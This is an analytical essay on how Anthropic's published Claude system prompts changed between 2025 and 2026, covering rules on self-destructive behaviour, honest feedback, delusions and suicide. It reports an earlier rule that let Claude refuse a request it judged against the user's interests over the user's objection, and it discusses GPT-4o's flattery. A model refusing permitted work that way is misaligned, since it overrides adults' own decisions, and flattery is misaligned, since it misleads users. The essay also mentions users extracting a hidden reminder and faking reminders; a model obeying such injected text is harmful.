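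Suppose a user asks Claude for a letter resigning from a secure job, effective tomorrow, with no other job lined up. Resigning may be a mistake, but it isn't self-destructive in the way the listed examples are. Under the October prompt, Claude first had to decide whether the letter served the user's interests. If it decided the letter didn't, it had to refuse, even if the user disagreed. To judge well, Claude would have needed to know about the user's savings, health, family and boss, but it might have had only three lines of text to work from.

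Without the sentence, Claude has no such veto. On the day Anthropic removed the sentence, it added a clause on pushing back, which uses the same phrase to describe how Claude should disagree with users, "with the user's best interests in mind". So Claude could warn the user about the notice period and the lost income, then leave the decision to the user and write the letter.

The deletion may have had little practical effect. Nobody has published evidence that Claude applied the sentence literally, and it seems unlikely that Claude models refused requests such as writing a resignation letter for most of 2025. The deletion does show that Anthropic no longer wanted the instruction for these two models. Retraining is unlikely to explain the change, because developers used the same identifier for Sonnet 4.5 before and after the revision. Anthropic gave no reason, but it may have found the sentence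 too broad, or redundant beside the more specific clause.

Prompts for later models also omit the sentence, but in April 2026 it was still in the latest entries for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. People who used those models after November 2025 may therefore have been subject to a rule that no longer applied to Sonnet 4.5 users.

### Edits since the first version

On 5 February 2026, in the first prompt for Opus 4.6, Anthropic added "self-harm" to the list after addiction, and added the first of several detailed self-harm rules to the same paragraph. The clause arguably covered self-harm already, since the list only gave examples and self-harm is clearly self-destructive, but the edit removed any doubt. The Opus 4.5 prompt had also mentioned self-harm in other instructions since November 2025.

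| Prompt | Change to the clause and its companion sentences |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | All three sentences appear |
| Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Same wording, now inside the wellbeing section |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, 19 November 2025 | "Best interests" sentence removed; "they" and "the human" become "the person" |
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | "Self-harm" added |
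| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Comma added before "even if"; ambiguous cases get their own paragraph |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026, and Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | Same wording as Opus 4.7 |

Read very literally, "even if the person requests this" seems to apply only to creating content when the comma is absent, but could also apply to encouraging and facilitating when it is present. Anthropic was probably just tidying the punctuation.

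The new paragraph break is slightly more awkward. In 2025 the sentence on ambiguous cases came straight after the list, so readers could easily see which cases it covered. In the Fable 5 prompt, it follows a passage about people who have had bad experiences with crisis services. It now reads like a general instruction for the whole wellbeing section, which may be what Anthropic intends.

By the time of Opus 5, Anthropic had shortened or rewritten many of the surrounding instructions, including those on tone and on Claude's own mistakes, but it had left this clause alone. Anthropic would probably have dropped a fix for a problem in one model during so many rewrites, so the clause looks like standing policy.

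### An example: harsh self-criticism

Suppose a user asks for a two-minute script to play as an alarm every morning. The user wants it to call them lazy, pathetic and a burden on their family, because they believe only shame works. Another user pastes in an essay due on Friday and asks for blunt criticism.

The clause's wording largely decides the first case. Insults that people direct at themselves are highly negative self-talk, and Claude would be writing them. Playing them every morning would reinforce the habit, and the user's request doesn't change that. Claude would also write the script only once, so it would not notice if the user was getting worse after a month of listening.

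The clause doesn't say what Claude should do instead of facilitating the behaviour. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 prompts, Anthropic told Claude to offer alternatives when it declined a request, but not to explain why it had declined, because explanations come across as "preachy and annoying". If a user asked for a script containing insults, Claude might then have written a milder one without mentioning that it had left them out. Anthropic dropped the instruction against explaining with Sonnet 4.5, so Claude can now explain the change in a sentence.

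The alternative can still be tough. It could remind the user that they promised to be at their desk by nine and broke that promise twice this week, then demand that they put both feet on the floor before the recording ends. This criticises the user's behaviour without judging their worth.

The clause doesn't apply to the essay, because the criticism is aimed at a piece of writing. Claude can say that the argument fails in the third paragraph, that two of the sources contradict the thesis and that the introduction should be cut. Claude would be misapplying the clause if it softened this criticism for the sake of the user's wellbeing. In its mid-2025 instructions on honest feedback, Anthropic told Opus 4 that honesty often serves people's long-term wellbeing best.

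Many requests fall between these two. The first user might want a comic drill sergeant who shouts "Up, you magnificent sloth!", an insult that few people would call highly negative. Careful readers could disagree about a practical script that uses the word "lazy" once.

Either conversation could also change direction. After reading the criticism, the second user might write that they are obviously too stupid for university and ask Claude to confirm it. Claude should respond to this self-criticism by standing by its verdict on the essay without extending it to the person. The first user might mention sleeping badly and feeling worthless for weeks. By October 2026, Anthropic had instructed Claude in the Opus 5 prompt to put the wellbeing of anyone in crisis or expressing distress ahead of "completing the task as asked", because a fluent and relevant answer can still do harm. In this case, Claude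 should probably stop discussing alarms and ask about the user.

### Adults who have made up their minds

An adult could reasonably object that none of this is Claude's business. People may lawfully drink heavily, fast or train through pain, and some say that harsh self-talk helps them. Claude knows only what they type, so it will sometimes mistake an unusual but harmless habit for a dangerous one. Because the clause applies "even if the person requests this", Claude would then discount the judgement of a user who knows the subject far better than it does.

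Part of the answer is that Claude withholds only its own help. The user with the alarm can still write the insults in five minutes and record them. This answer is weaker when users need something they couldn't easily produce themselves, such as a detailed training programme.

The 2026 prompts contain a fuller answer. Under the Fable 5 prompt, Claude "assumes the person is a capable adult and treats them as such" unless it suspects it is talking with a minor. The Opus 4.7 prompt from April had an instruction about minors but no such assumption about everyone else. The Opus 5 prompt repeats the Fable 5 line, and by 30 October it also had a short section on Claude's default stance. Under that section, Claude "defaults to helping" and declines only if its help would carry "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". A request doesn't reach that threshold just by being playful, edgy or awkward,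 so the drill sergeant is clearly allowed.

How the default applies to the original script of insults is less clear. One unpleasant alarm hardly creates a concrete risk of serious harm, so a user could argue that Claude must now write the script. But the word "only" can't be literal, because the November version of the same prompt has Claude avoid stories about real public figures and refuse to fill out a ballot, and neither rule depends on serious harm. The default makes more sense as a presumption for requests that no specific rule covers. Claude can also satisfy both instructions by writing a stern script without the contempt, which still helps the user.

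The Opus 5 prompt also says that Claude "respects the person's ability to make informed decisions". This wording comes from an instruction about crisis helplines and is still in the same paragraph as one, so it is weak evidence of a general promise of autonomy. The instruction about distress also limits the presumption of capability, and Claude has to recognise distress from text alone.

The objection was therefore strongest before November 2025, when the "best interests" sentence allowed Claude to refuse almost anything it considered unwise. It still has some force in borderline cases, where the outcome may depend on the model. The June prompt for Fable 5 has the line about capable adults but no section on defaulting to help, so a Fable 5 user who wanted the drill sergeant would have had less support from the prompt than an Opus 5 user had in October.

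## Delusions, weak ideas and honest feedback

Agreeing with someone's false belief flatters them, and if the belief comes from an illness, agreeing can also make them worse. Anthropic first wrote detailed rules for both situations on 31 July 2025, in new prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It told Claude to evaluate theories critically, to give honest feedback that people might not welcome, and to avoid reinforcing beliefs that seem to come from mania, psychosis or similar states. Two months later, Anthropic left the instructions on criticism and feedback out of the prompt for Sonnet 4.5. It has kept the clause on mania and psychosis in the prompts for later models but revised it substantially in November 2025 and May 2026.

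### The additions of July 2025

The first Claude 4 prompts, from May 2025, contained little about false beliefs. Anthropic told Claude to check a message for false statements if it was uncertain, but didn't say what to do when it found one.

The critical-evaluation clause filled that gap. Under it, Claude examines any theory, claim or idea instead of "automatically agreeing or praising". If the idea is dubious, incorrect, ambiguous or unverifiable, Claude respectfully points out the errors or missing evidence, and it doesn't call an incorrect theory true "just to be polite". This goes much further than the ban on opening praise, which would still allow a calm endorsement of the house-plant business.

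The word "unverifiable" could cause trouble because it covers most religious belief and much of philosophy. Anthropic addresses this at some length. When Claude discusses religious texts, literature, psychoanalytic theory or continental philosophy, it acknowledges that an interpretation may be symbolic and helps the user tell metaphor from factual claims. A user who says a tarot card "told" them to change jobs might mean that the picture helped them think, or that the cards predict the future. If the meaning is unclear, Claude can respond to both possibilities.

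Claude also has to present its criticism as its own opinion. This suits a disagreement about what a poem means, but it understates an error such as dividing by zero in a proof.

The honest-feedback clause is more about people's work and relationships. Claude gives accurate feedback even when it isn't what the person hopes to hear, tries to stay objective about interpersonal issues, and points out false assumptions. If a user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was right, Claude has heard only one side and can easily guess which answer would please the user. Under this clause, if the user's own account shows that they had cancelled on her twice, Claude should mention it. Anthropic justifies the clause by the person's long-term wellbeing, so here it explicitly treats avoiding flattery as part of looking after the user.

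The symptoms clause applies when Claude notices signs that someone "may unknowingly be experiencing" symptoms such as mania (a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with very little sleep), psychosis (losing touch with reality, as in delusions or hallucinations), dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings) or "loss of attachment with reality". Claude then avoids reinforcing the person's beliefs, shares its concerns openly, and can suggest that they talk to a professional or someone they trust. It also watches for growing detachment from reality in conversations that start with "seemingly harmless thinking".

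The word "unknowingly" limits the clause to people who don't recognize their own symptoms. A user who writes that they have bipolar disorder and can feel an episode starting already knows what is happening and doesn't need Claude to tell them.

In the same update, Anthropic added several clauses about Claude itself. Claude can step out of a role-play if the user seems confused about what Claude is, and it talks about its observable behaviour instead of claiming feelings. These clauses are relevant to delusions because a delusion can be about the chatbot. If a user becomes convinced that Claude is a conscious being with a secret message for them, a model that follows these rules should not support that belief.

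Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August with the same clauses. The wording is almost identical, except that Anthropic wrote "the person" in some places where the older prompts had "the human".

### GPT-4o and the reports of 2025

The July clauses followed a public argument about chatbots that agree too much. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it, because the update had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Newspapers also reported that year on people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots. The New York Times published one such account in June.

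Flattery and delusion are separate problems, but they can make each other worse. A model that calls every business plan brilliant will mostly waste people's money. If it also agrees with someone who is starting to believe they have been chosen to save the world, each reply reinforces the belief and probably makes the model more likely to agree again.

Anthropic published the July clauses without giving a reason, and nothing in the archive connects them with GPT-4o or the press reports. A connection with the press reports is plausible because the warning about harmless thinking that escalates matches what the newspapers described, but Anthropic could have seen the same pattern in conversations with Claude. The link to GPT-4o is less clear than it is for the ban on opening praise, because the July clauses came three months after OpenAI withdrew the update.

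### Only the symptoms clause survives

When Anthropic rewrote the prompt for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it copied the symptoms clause word for word into the new wellbeing section. It left out the clauses on critical evaluation and honest feedback, as well as the older instruction to check for false statements.

This left the prompt with only one explicit reason for Claude to challenge a false belief, a medical one. Claude's training presumably still led it to correct ordinary mistakes, so the practical effect may have been small. The push-back clause of November 2025 restored a non-medical reason to disagree, though in far less detail than the July text.

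In April 2026, the latest entries for the older models Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 still contained all three clauses.

### The long-conversation reminder

After a hundred messages, the system prompt is far back in the conversation, and a model can drift towards the tone of the most recent messages. The long-conversation reminder is meant to counter this by repeating instructions right before Claude answers. In the prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to follow the reminder if it is relevant and to "continue normally" if it isn't.

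In 2025, users got Claude to repeat the unpublished reminder and posted copies of it. These copies restated much of the July text, including the clauses on weak theories and mental health symptoms. If they are accurate, Anthropic kept asking for critical evaluation with Sonnet 4.5, but only in long conversations.

Users also complained that the reminder made Claude suspicious of ordinary people. For example, a novelist could spend an afternoon developing a plot with an enthusiastic Claude, which would then start questioning the ideas or the novelist's state of mind. The complaint is plausible because, judging by the reminder's name, the length of the chat triggers it rather than anything the user has said, and long chats are normal for people who write books or software.

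This could often go wrong even if Claude judged people quite well. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 long conversations involves somebody with symptoms of this kind, and that Claude recognises 90 per cent of them but wrongly suspects 1 per cent of everyone else. In 100,000 long conversations, it would correctly raise concerns with 90 people and wrongly raise them with 999. Only about one in twelve of those people would have the symptoms. A reminder that made Claude slightly more suspicious of everybody would worsen that ratio, although Claude might also recognise a few more people who needed help.

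Whether the mistakes are acceptable depends largely on how Claude acts on its suspicion. Asking a healthy novelist whether they have been sleeping properly does very little harm, but telling them that their plot suggests a loss of contact with reality is insulting and might stop them from using Claude for anything personal again.

The archive contains no reply from Anthropic to these complaints. In November 2025, Anthropic began telling Claude that it would never send reminders that reduce Claude's restrictions, and that users could add fake reminders to their own messages. This protects Claude against manipulation but doesn't help a user whom Claude wrongly suspects. A sentence about disagreement, which Anthropic added to the symptoms clause on the same day, comes closer to answering the complaints.

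Anthropic has kept the reminder, with one possible exception. It left the reminder off the list in the Opus 4.8 prompt in May 2026, but included it for Fable 5 twelve days later and for Opus 5 in July. Anthropic may have decided that Opus 4.8 didn't need it, or somebody may have forgotten to list it.

### Haiku 4.5 in October and November 2025

Anthropic revised the symptoms clause for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on 19 November 2025. The earlier wording in the dated entries matches a copy of the archive from late October, so this comparison doesn't rely on text that Anthropic changed afterwards.

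| Part of the clause | Haiku 4.5, 15 October 2025 | Haiku 4.5, 19 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Someone "may unknowingly be experiencing" symptoms | Someone "is unknowingly experiencing" symptoms |
| How Claude shares concerns | "Explicitly and openly", without "sugar coating them or being infantilizing" | "Openly" |
| What Claude watches for | "Escalating detachment from reality" | "Any mental health issues" that become clear as the conversation develops |
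| Disagreement with Claude | Not mentioned | Reasonable disagreement doesn't count as detachment from reality |

In the October wording, Anthropic warned Claude against softening its concern so much that the person missed it, and against talking to an adult as if to a child. In November Anthropic removed both warnings, along with the word "explicitly". The push-back clause it added to the same prompts that day partly replaces them, since it rules out condescending assumptions and calls for honesty. Even so, the November text gives a model less reason to be blunt about symptoms.

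The change to what Claude watches for affects more people. Depression, panic attacks and eating disorders usually involve no detachment from reality, so the October sentence didn't cover them. The November version does, though this was little improvement for users who already felt watched. It also says Claude should show consistent care for the person's "mental and physical wellbeing".

The sentence on disagreement guards against the opposite error. Without it, a model that is confident but wrong could treat a user's persistence as a symptom. For example, a model whose training data ended before June 2026 could have mistaken a user who mentioned that summer's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a conspiracy theorist.

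The hardest part of applying the sentence is deciding which disagreements are "reasonable", and the prompt leaves that to Claude. Someone with a firm delusion also thinks their disagreement is reasonable. Claude could look at how the person argues. A user who responds to objections, accepts some of them and can say what would change their mind is disagreeing in the ordinary way, even if their conclusion is absurd. But the prompt doesn't include this test, and many healthy people would fail it because they argue badly.

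The October prompt told Claude to avoid reinforcing "these beliefs", although the sentence had mentioned only symptoms. In November, Anthropic corrected this to "the relevant beliefs". It also cut "may" from the description of when the clause applies. Read strictly, the clause now requires actual symptoms rather than possible ones, but Claude still acts on "signs", so the change was probably just tidying.

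### Emotions, audits and diagnoses in 2026

Anthropic used the November wording for the next several models, up to Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It added four things in the Opus 4.8 prompt on 28 May.

Claude can now "validate the person's emotions without validating false beliefs". If a user is terrified because they think the neighbours are listening through the walls, Claude can say that living with such fear sounds exhausting, but it shouldn't say that the neighbours ought to stop. This gives Claude a way to be kind without agreeing, which the earlier versions lacked. Dwelling on the fear at length would conflict with a separate rule on reflective listening.

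When it raises concerns, Claude also avoids "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior". It brings up the concern kindly and changes the subject if necessary. Anthropic doesn't explain the rule, but one likely reason is that listing everything strange the user has said would feel accusatory. A long confession of Claude's own errors would also shift attention to Claude when the user needs it.

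The Opus 4.8 prompt also has a broad rule against making claims about anybody's mental state, conditions or motivation. Anthropic does give a reason for this rule, which is that Claude depends on what the user types and can't verify it. Claude therefore doesn't speculate about why people act as they do unless the user specifically asks. If a user says that their manager has ignored two emails, Claude shouldn't suggest jealousy. If the user already suspects a plot at work, that guess could do real harm by suggesting a motive for it.

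Finally, Anthropic stated that Claude is not a licensed psychiatrist and cannot diagnose anyone. Claude can recommend a doctor who can.

The Fable 5 prompt of 9 June is stricter. Anthropic told Claude not to name a diagnosis that the person hasn't disclosed, unless the person brings up the label first. If a user describes weeks of feeling flat and tired, Claude shouldn't attribute this to depression, because Anthropic counts that as a diagnostic claim "even when phrased conversationally". Claude can describe what the person is going through and suggest a doctor or therapist.

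The first Opus 5 prompt, from July, has the lines on emotions, on auditing and on being unable to diagnose, but it lacks the ban on undisclosed labels and the broad rule about mental states and motives. Opus and Fable are separate product lines, so these omissions don't show that Anthropic had changed its mind. Breunig and Willison both compared the Fable 5 prompt with its September successor. Neither mentioned a change to the rules on delusions or diagnosis, but both discussed only selected differences.

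The symptoms clause and the diagnosis rules seem to conflict. Claude has to notice signs of mania or psychosis and be open about its concern, but it can't say that the person has either condition. In the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 prompts, it is also supposed to avoid claims about the person's mental state.

### An example: a grand theory of physics

Suppose a user tells Claude that every particle's mass, measured in electron masses, is a power of the golden ratio, about 1.618. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, has a mass of about 207, and the golden ratio to the eleventh power is about 199. The tau, heavier still, has a mass of about 3,477, and the seventeenth power is about 3,571. The user asks whether this is a breakthrough.

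It isn't, but nothing so far suggests illness. Plenty of people enjoy looking for patterns in numbers. Claude can explain that the powers are fairly close together, so a number picked at random has roughly a one in six chance of landing within 4 per cent of one. Physicists have measured the muon's mass to better than one part in a million, so a formula that is off by 4 per cent is wrong. Claude might add that the proton, at about 1,836, isn't near any power. The closest are 1,364 and 2,207.

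The user replies that the proton shouldn't count because it is made of smaller particles. Claude should accept this good objection but point out that the muon is still a problem. If the user insists that some undiscovered correction will remove the error, they are being stubborn, but under the November 2025 sentence, Claude should not treat such a disagreement as a symptom.

Around midnight, the user mentions that they haven't slept for three nights and don't feel tired. They say car number plates have begun to show them the powers in order, which they take as a personal message, and they plan to resign in the morning to announce the theory. The symptoms clause now applies because of the sleeplessness and the personal message they see in the number plates, although the physics is no worse than before.

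The Fable 5 prompt forbids Claude from replying that this sounds like a manic episode, because the user hasn't mentioned mania. Under the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 prompts, Claude should also avoid saying "You are losing touch with reality," which contains no medical term but is still a claim about the user's mental state.

A reply that fits the rules would stay close to what the user has reported. Claude could say it is worried about the three nights without sleep and the number plates seeming to carry messages. It could ask the user to speak to a doctor as soon as possible, to call someone they trust tonight, and to hold off on resigning until they have done both. It could acknowledge how exciting the past few days must have felt, without suggesting that the user has made a discovery.

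This reply doesn't make a diagnosis, just as a teacher doesn't diagnose short-sightedness by telling parents that their child squints at the board and should see an optician. Like those parents, the user can probably guess what is suspected. Claude must have suspected something, or it would have had no reason to apply the symptoms clause. In effect, the rules limit what Claude asserts more than what it infers. This is sensible because steroid medicines, stimulant drugs or an overactive thyroid can produce similar symptoms, and Claude can't examine anyone.

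This makes the reply somewhat less clear. A user who reads the word "mania" can look it up and may recognise themselves, but they can easily dismiss a remark about sleep. The October 2025 instruction to be explicit and avoid sugar coating would have favoured a blunter reply. The July 2026 prompt for Opus 5 also seems slightly more permissive. Under it, Claude can't diagnose the user, but it could perhaps say that going without sleep and not feeling tired can be a sign of mania, and that a doctor should check. Under the Fable 5 rule, that sentence comes too close to attributing the user's state to a condition they haven't named.

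The rule against auditing is harder to apply if Claude made mistakes earlier. For example, if it called the muon result "remarkable" at eight o'clock, the user may now regard this as independent confirmation of the theory, and leaving it uncorrected would reinforce the belief. Anthropic also wants Claude to own its mistakes. One sentence saying that it overstated the muon result would probably satisfy both rules, whereas going through every message from the evening would not. An Opus 4.8 user might find the change of tone especially puzzling, because Anthropic also told that model not to attribute its behaviour to its system prompt.

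Even a well-written rule may fail after hours of friendly conversation. Discussing a new self-harm rule in the Fable 5.1 prompt, Breunig noted that safety concerns can conflict with affirming the user. He hoped an extra instruction would override the model's trained tendency to please. The same conflict arises here, because the user badly wants Claude to say the theory is right.

The user might also ask, "Do you think I'm manic?" Because they raised the label themselves, Claude can discuss it even under the Fable 5 prompt. It can explain what mania is and which of the things they described would make a doctor consider it. It still can't tell them whether they have it, and it should say so before encouraging them to make the phone call.

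## Suicide and self-harm instructions

In October 2025, the wellbeing section of the Haiku 4.5 prompt did not contain the word "suicide". Its only relevant guidance was the general clause on self-destructive behaviour. Anthropic wrote its first specific rules on suicide and self-harm for the Opus 4.5 prompt that November, and within a year suicide, self-harm and crisis services took up more of the section than any other subject. Some of the rules match ordinary clinical advice, but others forbid things clinicians often do, such as asking people directly about their safety.

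### The first rules, November 2025

The Opus 4.5 prompt of 24 November 2025 added four paragraphs on suicide and self-harm. They total about 190 words, slightly more than the rest of the wellbeing section, and Anthropic left them unchanged in January 2026.

Under one paragraph of the instructions, Claude answers factual questions about suicide or self-harm asked for research or general information, then notes that the topic is sensitive and offers to help find support if the person is affected personally. It doesn't list helplines unless asked. A student comparing national suicide rates would get the figures and an extra sentence or two. A single note is a minor interruption, but the rule has no exception for repeated questions, so a nurse preparing a training day might see the same note under twenty answers.

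Another paragraph applies when people mention distress or a difficult experience and then ask for information they could use to hurt themselves. Anthropic gives examples involving places, objects and medicines. Claude should withhold the information and respond to the distress. The mention of distress and the question can each look harmless alone, and a model that handles them separately may offer sympathy and then answer the question. For the 2025 paper *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Jared Moore and colleagues sent chatbots messages like this, and several chatbots supplied the information. One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles a question from that study, so Anthropic may have had the study in mind.

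Read literally, this rule covers many people who aren't suicidal. Someone who has described a painful divorce might ask whether a new prescription is safe to take with an old one, and Claude could do harm by withholding a warning about an interaction between the two drugs. Claude has to judge how closely the distress and the question are connected, although the rule doesn't include this step.

The third paragraph limits reflective listening, a basic counselling skill that involves repeating people's feelings back to them. Claude can still use it, but not in a way that "reinforces or amplifies" bad feelings. For example, if a user writes that nobody at work has spoken to them all week, Claude can say that this sounds lonely. Replying that they must feel invisible and abandoned would add two feelings the user hadn't mentioned.

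Friends can make each other feel worse in a similar way. The psychologist Amanda Rose, in *Co-rumination in the friendships of girls and boys* (2002), found that children who dwelt on problems together had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A language model may be especially prone to this, since one gloomy summary makes another more likely. But Anthropic has a good reason not to ban the technique outright. Its published protocol on suicide and self-harm risk describes making people feel heard as critical to stabilising a crisis.

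If Claude suspects a mental health crisis, it should avoid asking "safety assessment questions". Anthropic doesn't define the term, but such questions would normally include whether someone is thinking about suicide, has a plan or is safe at the moment. Claude can instead say that it is concerned and offer to provide resources. If the crisis is clear, it can offer them directly.

Anthropic didn't add any of these paragraphs to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts, even when it revised those prompts in January 2026. Two people in similar distress could therefore have been talking to models with quite different instructions.

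The only reason Anthropic gave in the prompt for the November rules was "an abundance of caution", in the rule on factual questions. In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which put pressure on other chatbot companies too. California then passed a law, in force since January 2026, that requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. Anthropic's protocol may be a response to this law, though whether the law's definition of a companion chatbot covers Claude is debatable.

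The prompt is also just one of several safeguards. In *Protecting the well-being of our users*, Anthropic describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on the Claude website for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, the site shows a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, which keeps a verified list of crisis services in more than 170 countries. The banner may be why the Opus 4.5 rules allow Claude to offer resources but don't require it. Anthropic also trains Claude on how to respond to these subjects, and had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. Anthropic didn't say whether any clause came from these advisers.

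### Firmer instructions in February 2026

In the Opus 4.6 prompt of 5 February 2026, Anthropic told Claude not to suggest coping techniques for self-harm that use discomfort, pain or sensory shock, saying that these "reinforce self-destructive behaviors".

Anthropic also added two rules about helplines. The first is that Claude should give accurate, current details, with the example of an eating-disorder helpline that no longer operates. The second forbids categorical claims about confidentiality or the involvement of authorities. Helplines differ, and some contact emergency services without the caller's agreement if they believe a life is in immediate danger. If a user says they would call if they could be certain that nobody would send the police, Claude should not promise this, even though that would be the most persuasive reply. A caller who found out that Claude had misled them might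 never call again. Claude can suggest that they look up the helpline's policy or ask about it at the start of the call.

Twelve days later, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.6 much firmer instructions. It "should" provide resources, whereas Opus 4.6 "can" offer them. If a person seems to be in crisis or expresses suicidal thoughts, Claude is to give crisis resources immediately, along with whatever else it says, without first asking for clarification. Anthropic also extended the ban on assessment questions to any "risk assessment" by Claude, and told it to avoid questions that "might pull the person deeper".

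Giving a helpline number immediately makes sense because the user may never send another message, but some people will get a number they didn't need. "I can't do this any more" could refer to a job, a marriage or being alive. Opus 4.6 could express concern and offer to find support, while Sonnet 4.6 would probably give the number before finding out what the user meant. Anthropic evidently sees a risk in going too far, because it uses longer test conversations to check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and provides resources "without being overbearing". Claude could satisfy both aims by giving the number and asking a clarifying question in the same reply.

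Sonnet 4.6 also must not validate a user's reluctance to seek professional help or contact crisis services, "even empathetically". It can acknowledge how the person feels and encourage them again to seek help. This could backfire with someone who is understandably afraid of being kept in hospital against their will. If Claude avoids the subject and repeats its suggestion, it may sound scripted. Saying "that fear makes sense" would acknowledge the feeling, but a cautious model might leave it out because it comes close to validating the reluctance.

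In April, Anthropic returned to the milder crisis wording from Opus 4.6 in the Opus 4.7 prompt and left out the rule on reluctance. It may have judged that only Sonnet needed the firmer version, or it may have reused the previous Opus text without considering the Sonnet changes.

### Safety plans and bad experiences of care

The Opus 4.7 prompt of 16 April 2026 has one new rule on suicide, about safety planning and means restriction. A safety plan is a short written list of what a person will do if suicidal thoughts return. Means restriction is making it harder for them to reach anything they might use to hurt themselves. Under the rule, Claude doesn't name, list or describe methods when it discusses either with someone who has suicidal thoughts or urges to self-harm, even to say what the person should put out of reach. Anthropic's reason is that mentioning methods "may inadvertently trigger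 the user".

By 9 June, Anthropic had extended its ban on certain coping techniques, in the Fable 5 prompt, to include those that imitate the appearance of self-harm. It also gave a fuller reason for the ban, that recreating "the sensation or imagery" reinforces the pattern instead of interrupting it.

The same prompt has a clause for people who describe being harmed by crisis services or mental health care. It instructs Claude to acknowledge the experience and still offer resources, without reciting the details, condemning the whole system or agreeing that avoiding help in future is rational. Anthropic explains that the bad encounter is real, but that expecting all future help to go the same way is a prediction Claude "should not make for them".

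This clause is better reasoned than the Sonnet 4.6 rule because it separates what happened from what will happen. Suppose a user says that a helpline once sent the police to their home and that they will never call one again. Claude can say that this sounds frightening and that it understands why they would hesitate. It can't promise that the police won't be sent again, since that would break the rule on confidentiality and authorities. It could mention other sources of help, such as a doctor they already trust, a friend, or a different helpline whose policy they can check beforehand. The clause is harder for Claude to apply if the user has had five bad experiences rather than one. The user then has some evidence for predicting another, and a reply that treats each experience as an exception could sound as if Claude doesn't believe them.

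Fable 5's prompt has no paragraph on suspected crises, so the published text does not bar the model from asking safety-assessment questions. The omission is surprising because Anthropic largely addressed this model's regressions on suicide and self-harm by changing the app's prompt. Some of the new rules in the June text may be among those changes.

The Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September has one more sentence on self-harm, which instructs Claude not to tell someone that self-harm "works, helps, or does something for them", even if they say so themselves. This rule prompted Breunig's remark about safety conflicting with a model's tendency to affirm the user.

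Users who say that self-harm calms them are probably describing a real, if brief, effect. The psychologist David Klonsky reviewed 18 studies in *The functions of deliberate self-injury* (2007) and found strong evidence that people injure themselves mainly to relieve overwhelming emotion. The rule doesn't require Claude to deny this. Claude can say that the user was looking for relief and talk about other ways to find it, without itself saying that self-harm helps. But a standard reflective reply, such as "it sounds like it helps you cope", would break the rule, so Claude has to respond to what the person said without repeating it, which is harder to do well.

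### The gap in the Opus 5 prompt

In its first prompt for Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic kept the rules on factual questions, risky information, safety planning and helplines, as well as the narrower 2026 ban on coping techniques. It omitted the limit on reflective listening and the whole paragraph on suspected crises, including the ban on safety-assessment questions.

Both paragraphs were in the prompt by 30 October. Their wording matches the Opus 4.5 prompt from eleven months earlier, except that Anthropic corrected "in crises" to "in crisis". The page doesn't mark them as new.

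The gap lasted fourteen weeks. Anthropic then reused the old text, which suggests either that somebody had left it out by accident or that Anthropic had tried a shorter prompt and found that Opus 5 still needed it. If Anthropic had discovered a new fault in Opus 5, it would probably have written a new rule for it. During the gap, the prompt still put the wellbeing of anyone in crisis ahead of the task they had asked for.

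The table compares the published prompts for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

| Rule | First of these prompts to include it | Later prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing note on factual answers | Opus 4.5 | None |
| Withholding risky information from someone in distress | Opus 4.5 | None |
| Limit on reflective listening | Opus 4.5 | Opus 5 (July) |
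| No safety-assessment questions | Opus 4.5 | Fable 5, Opus 5 (July), Fable 5.1 |
| No coping techniques based on pain or shock | Opus 4.6 | None |
| No promises about confidentiality or authorities | Opus 4.6 | None |
| No validating of reluctance to seek help | Sonnet 4.6 | All, though the Fable prompts have a narrower rule |
| No naming of methods in safety planning | Opus 4.7 | None |
| How to respond to past bad experiences of care | Fable 5 | Opus 5 (all versions) |
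| No telling people that self-harm works | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 (October and November) |

### Should Claude ask about suicide?

Suicide prevention courses generally teach people to ask whether someone is thinking about suicide. The American 988 Lifeline advises worried friends and relatives to ask directly, and helpline staff routinely ask callers.

Studies haven't found that asking people about suicide gives them the idea, though many people worry that it could. Madelyn Gould and colleagues, in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), randomly gave 2,342 American high-school students a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students who had been asked were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014),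 and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, told clinicians in its 2022 guideline on self-harm not to use risk scales to predict suicide, and not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. Joseph Franklin and colleagues had found in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), a meta-analysis of 365 studies, that known risk factors predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. NICE still wants a trained professional to talk to the patient in detail about their needs and safety.

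A clinician who hears that a patient has a plan can arrange to see them the same day, involve their family or call an ambulance. Claude can only encourage the user to contact someone who can do these things, and it could do that without asking about a plan. A user might also answer "no" because they are ashamed, and Claude might then wrongly move on. When a user or third party reports a concern to Anthropic, the company assesses how specific and imminent the risk is through internal procedures outside the chat.

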